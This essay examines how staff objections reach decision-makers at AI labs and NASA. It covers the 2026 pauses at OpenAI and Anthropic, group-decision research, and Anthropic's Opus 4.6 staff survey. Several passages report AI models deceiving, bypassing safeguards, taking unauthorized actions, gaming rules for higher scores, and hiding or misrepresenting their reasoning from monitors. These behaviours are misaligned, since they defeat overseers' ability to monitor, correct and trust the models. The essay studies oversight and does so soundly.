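In March 2026 OpenAI shelved its erotic ChatGPT feature indefinitely. Employees had questioned whether it served the company's mission, but The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other pressures. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of illegal acts that were hard to filter out. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little gain, and The Next Web suggests their objection may have been decisive. The feature still had no launch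 date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

All five steps eventually held, but the advisers' unanimous opposition in January was not enough by itself. An executive could fairly reply that the company was still working on the safeguards then and cancelled the launch when they didn't work.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in early January after a leave of absence, according to The Wall Street Journal's report as carried by The Currency. The company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false." Unnamed people told the Journal that she had opposed adult mode before she was fired, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated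 to any issue she had raised.

The order of events doesn't establish retaliation, and the published reports contain no evidence that would show whether it happened. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, some colleagues may have decided that opposing a product was dangerous.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 looks more like a case of the process working. The model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but also more deceptive, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and having it persist when the task gets difficult. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat behavioural faults like these as grounds for stopping a launch.

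It is unclear how much dissent the decision involved. The researchers who raised concerns may have had to argue with executives who wanted to launch, or they may have reported bad results to people who readily agreed. The July incident may also have made executives more receptive. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where most of the model's incidents had happened.

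### Which objections become public

| Case | Furthest point the concern is known to have reached | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | A manager; what the committee received is in dispute | Unnamed sources, and a reply from the manager |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Reporters, after the launch | Three unnamed employees, and a company reply |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The people deciding, who overruled it | The company's own account |
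| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Executives, who put the schedule first | Emails that reporters saw |
| Adult mode, 2026 | The company, which dropped the plan after other problems arose | Unnamed sources, and the company's confirmation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The company, which withheld the model | A named official's statement, and press reports |

The two best-documented failures both came at the fifth step, but this does not show that most warnings fail there, because earlier failures are much less likely to become public. Someone can show a reporter an email sent to an executive, but there is no record when a tester decides to say nothing or a team leader softens a sentence before passing it on.

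Objections that turned out to be wrong are also missing from the public record, as they are from studies of disasters. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year when it published its account of the sycophancy problem, but it did not say how often its testers had been uneasy about the others. It is therefore unknown how much more often they were uneasy before bad updates than before good ones. Successful objections usually go unreported too, because a company that spends two weeks fixing a fault has no reason to announce that an employee insisted on it.

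Employees who talk to reporters are also unlikely to be typical, since those who are satisfied with the process have little reason to come forward. When sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge how close they were to the decision. Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is, since the many articles on Bard go back to one investigation by The New York Times, which also reported the emails about monitoring. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed the lawsuit in its article on the emails. OpenAI denies the claims.

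### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a long social media post. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives." He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to build it before a less responsible rival did, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

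Coxon warned about Anthropic's future conduct rather than objecting to a release. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He feared that it would later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. Anthropic answered that it had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks and developed its models with extensive safeguards, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*.

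He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares. Giving up the shares suggests that he meant his warning, and makes it hard to dismiss as promotion for the company. It is weak evidence that he was right, because people can also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Four months is also a short time to see how a company behaves under pressure.

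Two senior colleagues who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

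The post contained little that was new to Anthropic employees. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Kassing's term for such earlier objections is lateral dissent, meaning dissent expressed to co-workers. After Coxon left, workers at AI companies urged their top executives to pause development, six people told the Times. Coxon's exit seems to have led them to voice their objections.

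This fits the prediction that a first objection prompts others to speak up, and the chat messages are some evidence that they already had doubts. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation, said people had kept quiet in public for fear of seeming alarmist. But even before Coxon's post, employees at several companies had met after the July incident to discuss what to do, and many had agreed that AI was developing too fast.

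Some AI staff wanted something more lasting than a group chat. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. She told people thinking of resigning to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI models. By then the dispute was over what one company should do if the others kept going. Both companies were preparing to go public, and both feared that agreeing with competitors to slow down might break antitrust law. Better internal channels could not have removed those obstacles, because employees and executives already largely agreed about the danger.

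### Disagreement over unreleased models

By November 2026, the debate had shifted to models that Anthropic and OpenAI had built but not released. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Training had made the models better at getting around rules when cheating earned a higher score. Some had also hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading version of it.

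The employees disagreed among themselves. Some thought that researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. An executive told only that "staff are worried" would not know which group's concerns to address.

Keeping a model inside the company would not prevent the kind of accident that had already happened during tests. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that a model is not safe merely because it is internal. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees still feared that executives would put profit first.

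Two dozen sources are enough to establish that a serious disagreement exists, but not how many employees hold each view, especially since some of the sources worked outside the two companies. The report also didn't describe specific objections to named models, with dates and replies, so it is hard to tell how far any one concern had progressed. The disagreement did at least become public while the companies could still decide what to do with the models.

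### What caused the pauses

Both companies had interrupted some of their work during the summer. In August, OpenAI announced a pause in some model work, including two weeks without reinforcement learning. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. In late September, OpenAI announced another pause, in the training of its most advanced models.

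Some people in the industry credited the staff for the pauses. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The letter later passed 1,300 signatures. Nolan wrote in her report on Coxon that the pauses were partly a response to it.

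The letter was an unusual kind of dissent, however, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. Its signatories also asked for a mechanism covering the whole industry, rather than for one company to stop certain tests. And since the incidents had prompted the letter, any effect it had was partly due to them.

The work the companies paused fits the incidents more closely. Anthropic stopped the kinds of tests and training in which models had misbehaved, and told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it runs models. It resumed most of the training before it told the public about the pause. A company trying mainly to satisfy a public letter would probably have announced the pause at once, though Anthropic's own staff may have known about it.

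OpenAI's reasons were more mixed. It had found that Astra, its upcoming model, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, and Altman said the company had always intended to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work. Astra had not been involved in the July incident, so its possible risks were a separate reason to slow down. The September pause followed the discovery that another model had bypassed its safeguards.

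In emails sent months before the incident, two employees asked OpenAI for better monitoring of its tests, but executives put the schedule first. After the incident, the company accepted a delay and installed more monitoring. The request was broadly the same both times, but by August the company had seen its own models attack other organisations. This is strong evidence that staff concern alone had not been enough to make the company put monitoring ahead of the schedule.

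Staff concern may still have had an effect after the incident. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He is an outsider, and Axios did not report why each person had left. But a company that depends on a small number of skilled researchers has good reason to fear losing them, and this may have led executives to accept a longer pause than they otherwise would have.

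Coxon's resignation could not have caused the August pauses, because it came after them. It might have influenced the late September pause, although a new safety failure contributed to that one. Most likely, the incidents and test results determined when the companies paused and what they stopped, while staff pressure made pausing easier to accept. Comparing companies would not separate the causes, because Google and Meta had also had incidents and their employees had also signed the letter. The dated internal messages in which someone first proposed each pause and explained why would be better evidence.

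## Collecting independent judgements before the decision

Most of the objections that preceded AI releases between 2023 and 2026 came from people who raised them without being asked. A company that relies on such objections misses the concerns of people who stay silent. It can ask everyone who has tested a model for their opinion before they hear anyone else's. Anthropic came close to this in February 2026, when it surveyed 16 staff about its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Research on group decisions gives reasons to ask people separately, and Anthropic's survey shows how much the results depend on how the questions are worded and the answers are counted.

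### What a discussion leaves out

The alternative is a group meeting, where people tend to talk about what they all already know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best when all the facts were considered. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, about 18% did, although the four members still had all the facts between them. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

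Suppose four reviewers are considering a release. They all know the same three facts in its favour, and each also knows a different fact against it. Each reviewer therefore knows three facts in favour and one against, while the group as a whole knows three in favour and four against. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a shared fact has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance. On average, the discussion includes 2.3 of the facts in favour of the release and 1.2 of those against it, so it favours the wrong answer even if everyone is honest.

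Mentioning a fact may not be enough either. Colleagues can vouch for a fact they already know, which makes it seem more reliable, and people tend to discount anything that conflicts with their initial view. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012) and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

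Release reviews can produce a hidden profile because everyone shares some information, while other information is known to only one reviewer. For example, one person has run the cybersecurity tests and another has read the logs from internal use, but everyone has seen the summary slide.

### Disagreement before the meeting

Groups do better at these tasks when their members disagree from the start. For *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Felix Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members began with different favourites chose the best one significantly more often, even when none of them favoured that candidate at first. They did better still when one member favoured the best candidate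 at the start. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

A dissenter can therefore be useful without being right, because the others have to explain themselves and share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. But the experiment had a correct answer that the group could work out from the facts, whereas a release decision may depend on facts that nobody has and that discussion cannot produce.

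An executive can avoid suppressing disagreement that already exists by controlling when people learn one another's views. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the outset paid less attention to the information that followed. Opening a review by asking who is in favour of launching is therefore a mistake. It is better for people to write down their views privately and then discuss the evidence before anyone reveals the totals.

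The best-known account of bad group decisions is Irving Janis's *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Janis studied failures such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and argued that members of close-knit groups value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plans. He chose his main cases because they had ended badly, so he could not tell how many close-knit groups decide well. Experiments have given the theory only weak support, and a 1998 review by Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis found little evidence for the theory as a whole, in particular for the idea that close-knit groups decide worse. There is better evidence that a leader who announces a preference early narrows the discussion. Hidden profiles are a better guide to designing a review, since they can lead to bad decisions even among strangers who feel no pressure to agree.

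### Assigned critics and sincere ones

If nobody objects, an organisation can appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on the method, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing an expert's recommendation without criticism. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared appointed critics with a sincere dissenter. Groups produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter, whether or not the group knew what the appointed critics really believed. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held.

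These results are compatible, because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism and Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. A company may gain something by appointing a critic if it has no sincere dissenter, but if it has one, it should let her make her case instead of asking a colleague to imitate her. Nemeth's groups were also generating ideas in a laboratory, which is quite different from persuading a general or a chief executive to change course.

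Israel has tried assigned dissent on a much larger scale. Its military intelligence service had judged war unlikely before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973. Afterwards, the service set up a small unit to argue against the service's own assessments, known as *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the service's research division, described a unit of experienced officers whose papers went directly to the main decision-makers. In principle, this design fixes several of the faults that led to the loss of the two shuttles, because the unit had permission to disagree and its papers did not have to pass through the people it criticised.

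On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. According to Israeli press reports, the unit had warned in the preceding weeks that Hamas might start a confrontation, against the prevailing view that Israel had deterred it. The reports do not show that the unit foresaw an invasion on that scale, and its warnings did not change the army's preparations enough to stop the attack.

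One likely reason is that readers learn to discount a critic whose job is to disagree. Suppose the unit writes a contrary paper before 80% of wrong assessments and 70% of right ones. The likelihood ratio is only 1.14, so a paper raises the chance of error from 5% to 5.7%, and a busy general can reasonably skim it. The unit could make its papers more informative by stating in each one how likely the contrary view is to be right. A paper with a 30% estimate would then stand out from a dozen with 2%. The unit would also have to admit, in most papers, that it agreed with the original assessment.

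Sincere warnings can also be dismissed. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had warned that July that a Hamas exercise closely resembled an attack plan Israel already had. A colonel responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary, although the analyst had real evidence and plainly believed what she wrote. As with other disasters, the published record leaves out warnings from earlier years that came to nothing, so we can't tell from it how much weight the colonel should have given this one.

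### Premortems and sealed estimates

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Before work starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading one reason aloud until they have read them all. Because everyone does the same exercise, nobody has to play the critic, and a person who would feel disloyal predicting failure can explain an imaginary one without embarrassment.

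Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. The experiment measured how many reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. In later work, Klein and two colleagues found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident to begin with. A premortem also produces a list of worries without indicating how likely each one is, and a release team can list many possible disasters even for a safe model.

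With sealed estimates, each person privately writes down a probability, and the organiser collects the answers before anyone discusses them. This keeps the estimates independent of rank and of whoever speaks first. Writing their answers alone would have protected Asch's participants from the group's influence in the same way. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, people see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons and then estimate again.

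Averaging the numbers is not enough, though. Suppose three testers all start from a 5% chance that a release is a misjudgement. Each then sees a different worrying result that is twice as likely if the release is a misjudgement. All three write down about 10%, so the average is also about 10%. But the results are independent, so someone who knew all three would double the odds three times, from 1:19 to 8:19, and arrive at about 30%. The average is too low because, as in a hidden profile, each tester has counted only her own evidence.

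An organiser should therefore collect reasons with probabilities, circulate the reasons without names, and ask for a second estimate. In the example, the testers should all move towards 30%. If they do not, they may have found that two of the results came from the same faulty test, in which case the lower figure may be right.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If it could, Anthropic's safety policy required a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Automated tests could no longer settle the question, because the model had passed most of them. Anthropic based its decision mainly on an internal survey, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6.

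Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools and supporting software could make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure, reasoning that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who rarely use a model also know less about it.

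Eleven people answered that a replacement was unlikely. Three thought it likely with three months of improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their views. It reported that all of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic gave the result as 0 of 16. In its February risk report, it wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold as defined. The report did not mention the five original answers, but it referred readers to the part of the system card that gave them.

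Several of the five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with a yes, for instance that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, so Anthropic had reason to check whether they had misread the question. But the other 11 could have misread it too, perhaps by imagining a much harder test than Anthropic meant.

Suppose 25 of 100 staff think the model could do the job, and one person in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey will record 35 yes answers, including 15 given by mistake. If the company checks and corrects only the yes answers, the count drops to 20, because nobody asks the five people who meant yes but answered no. The count was ten too high and is now five too low, even if no one feels any pressure. If some people also give way when a colleague asks whether they are sure, the count falls further.

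Two outside readers noticed this at once, though neither had seen the conversations. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, asked whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to answer yes. He also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had better access because Anthropic gave it the survey questions and summaries of the follow-ups. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no reason in those summaries to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though METR did not see the exchanges themselves. It classed possible bias from the follow-ups as a minor issue.

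METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person had clearly been answering something different. In its original review, METR called Anthropic's counting of a missing response as a negative one a significant issue. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR dropped the criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

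The answer scale was a more serious problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at zero. If all 16 had put it at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Mowshowitz made a similar objection before METR did. He argued that to rule out a dangerous ability, a company has to show that it is very unlikely, and that a 10% chance should be enough to apply the stricter safeguards.

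The survey's wording could also have biased the answers downward. Its title named the stricter safety level that the company was trying to rule in or out, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling respondents the survey's purpose, but thought the framing might lead them to understate what the model could do.

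METR considered 16 responses too few, though it rated this as a minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample and all had sincerely said no, up to 17% of the company's technical staff could still have thought the answer was yes, at 95% confidence. With 132 people, the number of engineers and researchers Anthropic surveyed for another study, the figure would have been about 2%. However, more respondents reduce only the uncertainty about what staff think. If the staff have all heard the same talk about the model's weaknesses, 132 answers may contain little more evidence about the model than 16.

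METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The programmers overestimated AI, and that error alone would make the staff's low opinion of Opus 4.6 more credible. But METR especially doubted that people could predict how much better a model would do with tools they had barely used. On a test of speeding up computer code, for example, Opus 4.6 reached 190 times the original speed with Anthropic's standard software and 427 times with an experimental version. Mowshowitz hoped that everyone surveyed had known about the experimental version. If only a few had, the survey contained a hidden profile.

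The survey asked about full replacement, so even a perfect version would have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that research could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and analysis while people only chose the direction. The danger Anthropic was trying to rule out could therefore be present even if every respondent correctly said that the model was no substitute for a colleague.

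METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. The months of public use can't justify the February release, because they came after it. But Anthropic also showed METR unpublished material, including an analysis of internal use and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR considered meaningful evidence of lower risk. If Anthropic had that material before the release, its decision may well have been sound on the evidence it had, although the survey gave it little support.

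### What became of the survey

Anthropic repeated the survey in April for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, with 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had before, but this time it published the original answers without doing so. This avoided the one-sided correction, though people may still have misread the question.

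Before any follow-up, 5 of 16 people (31%) gave an answer other than "unlikely" about Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the comparable figure was 5 of 18 (28%), even though Anthropic judged that the new model's abilities had improved faster than the previous trend. A survey that gives about the same result for a much stronger model is a poor early warning, whatever the reason. With so few respondents, the true share could have risen considerably without showing up, and respondents may also have understood the question differently each time.

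Anthropic called the April results consistent with the model not being a replacement. Zvi objected to that standard in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, and a reader spelled out the better question of whether the results would be inconsistent with the model being a replacement. If a similar split is likely whether or not the model is a replacement, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the survey can't rule out either possibility.

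By then the survey mattered less. Under the revised safety policy, the test was whether models could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The April decision rested mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who drew on conversations with employees and on watching them work. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgement.

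When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic reported no replacement survey. It cited everyday experience with the model, examples of failure from a sample of 886 uses, the trend in test scores, and unpublished internal measures. METR quickly tested the model on 38 difficult tasks. It thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, cited much the same kinds of evidence and again reported no survey. For August, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes a test of how well models substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3%, and an unreleased model 62.8%.

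The change was an improvement in one respect, because records of real failures are better evidence about a model than opinions on a coarse scale. But the February and April system cards showed that about three in ten of the staff surveyed had at first disagreed with the official view, and the June and July cards give no such count. When an official forms an impression from many conversations, outsiders can't find out how many people disagreed, and the official may not know either, since employees choose what to tell her.

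### The survey, redesigned

A better version would keep the idea of asking staff directly and change almost every question.

| Part of the survey | The February version | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| Title and introduction | Named the safety level at stake and the decision to be made | "What can this model do in your work?", with a note that high and low answers are equally useful |
| Experience | METR wanted a clearer account of how much access people had had | "How many hours have you used this version, for which tasks and with which tools?" |
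| The job in question | A "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher | A one-page job description, and three borderline cases that everyone must classify before going on |
| Main question | Lowest option: anything below 50% | "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the model can do this job now? And within three months, with modest improvements to its tools?" |
| Strengths and gaps | A table about abilities "we don't expect to see" | "Which parts of the job can it do, which can't it do, and how do you know?" |
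| Speed | An estimate of one's own gain in productivity | The same estimate, checked against timed tasks with and without the model |
| Partial automation | Full replacement was the crucial question | "How much faster would your team's research go if the model did everything except choose the direction?" |
| Private evidence | New question | "What have you seen that most of your colleagues probably haven't?" |
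| Premortem | New question | "It is three months from now and the model is doing this job. What did we overlook?" |

The borderline cases address the misunderstanding that Anthropic found in February. For example, a case might describe a model that finishes most tasks but needs an hour of correction a day. If people disagree about whether that counts as a replacement, the organiser finds out before anyone answers the main question and can clarify the definition for everyone.

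The company can survey both heavy users and a broader group, and report the results separately so that any difference between them is visible. If the heavy users average 20% and everyone else 2%, the heavy users may have unusually easy work, or they may know something the others don't.

Someone with no stake in the release date should run the survey. If answers need checking, she should send the same written question to everyone, or to a random selection from both sides, and keep the original answers next to the revised ones. The report should record people who don't answer as non-respondents. She should then circulate the evidence people gave, without their names or estimates, and collect a second round of estimates. The report should include both rounds and, if the second is lower because somebody explained away an odd result, the explanation.

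The company also has to decide in advance what the results will mean, because if it sets thresholds after seeing the answers, it can always choose ones that allow the launch. Anthropic set no threshold in February, although it expected many staff to say yes about a model that had crossed the line. Mowshowitz asked how many yes answers it would have taken. A company might, for example, commit to applying the stricter safeguards if the average estimate exceeds 5%, and to investigating any single estimate above 50% before the release.

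The choice of average also matters. If ten of 16 people answer 1%, three answer 10%, two answer 30% and one answers 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. On the February scale, 15 of the 16 would have ticked "unlikely", and a single follow-up conversation could have made the answers unanimous. The report should print all 16 numbers, because the evidence behind the 60% is the most useful thing for the decision-maker to read next.

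After three months, the company can compare the forecasts with what the model did. One release would provide little evidence, but over 10 or 20 the company would begin to learn whose high estimates usually precede trouble. It could then calculate the likelihood ratio of an objection from its own records.

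## Formal routes for taking a disagreement upward

Formal dissent procedures let an employee make someone reconsider a decision, because somebody has to review the objection and answer it. A survey can show an executive that one of her staff expects trouble, but it doesn't require a review. NASA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the US State Department all have formal dissent procedures, and there is some evidence of how people use them and why they avoid them.

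### How NASA's Formal Dissent works

After NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, investigators told it to set up an engineering authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Each is a chain of specialists that runs alongside a project's managers and gets its power from the head of NASA. Their funding is independent of the projects they oversee, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018). NASA's safety staff lacked that independence before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

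The separation is less complete at lower levels of the organization. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) reports that at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, a project's lead systems engineer also serves as its engineering authority. This engineer works with the project manager every day and may therefore find it awkward to help a colleague overturn the manager's decision.

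An employee who dislikes a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s*, an older guide to the formal dissent procedure, leaves that choice to the employee but tells her not to dissent over a mere preference or a decision she can live with. The procedure has six steps.

1. She raises the problem while the decision is still open. The technical authorities should look for people who disagree and try to settle the matter within the project.
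2. If the project decides against her, she asks for a Formal Dissent through the technical authority for that subject.
3. She and the other side write a joint memo. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each side recommends. In an urgent case they can present this orally and write it up afterwards.
4. The next level of management decides, together with the technical authority at that level. The level above also learns that the dispute exists.
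5. Management records the decision, gives the dissenter a copy and keeps it with the project's records.
6. If she is still not satisfied, she can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator.

The joint memo is probably the most valuable part of this design. The objector helps write what senior managers will read, which makes it much harder for anyone to drop an awkward condition before it reaches them. According to the FAQ, other programmes that used such memos found that writing made disputes less personal and sometimes resolved them before they went higher.

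The procedure was called Dissenting Opinion until 2020. In a memo to its centres, NASA (2020) explained that the old name implied a dissent could rest on something other than data. NASA's leaders also rejected a proposal to let each centre settle dissents itself, because this would have closed the route to the Administrator. Instead, they let a centre's director send an urgent dissent straight to headquarters. Each centre must also keep a list of its dissents and how far each one went. The memo calls for "timely" review but sets no deadline.

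NASA requires dissent to have a clear and sound rationale and excludes vague opposition, which keeps out disputes about taste. But the emphasis on data can also exclude early warnings, which are often vague. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had a sound reason without the numbers to support it. How well the process handles such warnings depends largely on whether a reviewer accepts "nobody has tested this" as a rationale.

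Hyde and colleagues also describe "churn", their word for disputes that drag on without a resolution, and list three causes. People may threaten to dissent, or raise a disagreement too late. They may file a dissent, lose, and go on objecting. Or the programme may accept a risk while people who strongly disagree keep complaining but never file. They call this last cause the most common. That is an impression from experienced engineers rather than a count, but it suggests that many people at NASA who could file a Formal Dissent don't.

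### The decision about Starliner's crew

In June 2024, on its first crewed flight, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then spent about eleven weeks deciding whether to bring them home in Starliner or leave them on the station until a SpaceX capsule could collect them early in 2025.

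By August, Boeing was confident that Starliner was safe. Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, had informally polled the board considering the question. Some members were ready to say yes, some leaned towards no, and others wanted more data. According to SpaceNews, he told reporters that there were no formal dissents because the board had not made a recommendation. NASA (2024) said that its leaders would hear and reconcile any dissents at a final review. At that review, on 24 August, they decided to bring Starliner back without its crew.

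The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) mentions rumours of formal dissents, but officials said the final decision was unanimous. Steve Stich, who managed the programme that had hired Boeing, said there was a "tense technical discussion" but no yelling. According to Inverse (2024), he also said the teams had been "very split".

NASA's later investigation gave a much worse picture of the summer. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) describes how investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. One recalled yelling in meetings, though Stich may have been talking about a different meeting. Because managers published no agenda, people felt they had to attend every meeting in case it decided how the crew would return. Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

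One person told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed," according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). This person stopped because speaking up seemed futile, rather than out of fear. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes a passage describing the same feeling among the technical authorities, who thought that managers undervalued or ignored their input. Others believed that the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing all the views, and the investigators concluded that this belief itself led people to stay silent.

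None of these accounts identifies a Formal Dissent filed over the crew's return. According to Hyde and colleagues, people can file one only after a decision has been made, and there was no decision until late August. That decision favoured the people who had doubted the capsule. The procedure was therefore of little use during the weeks when people were giving up on speaking, and the lack of a known filing does not by itself show that they were afraid to use it.

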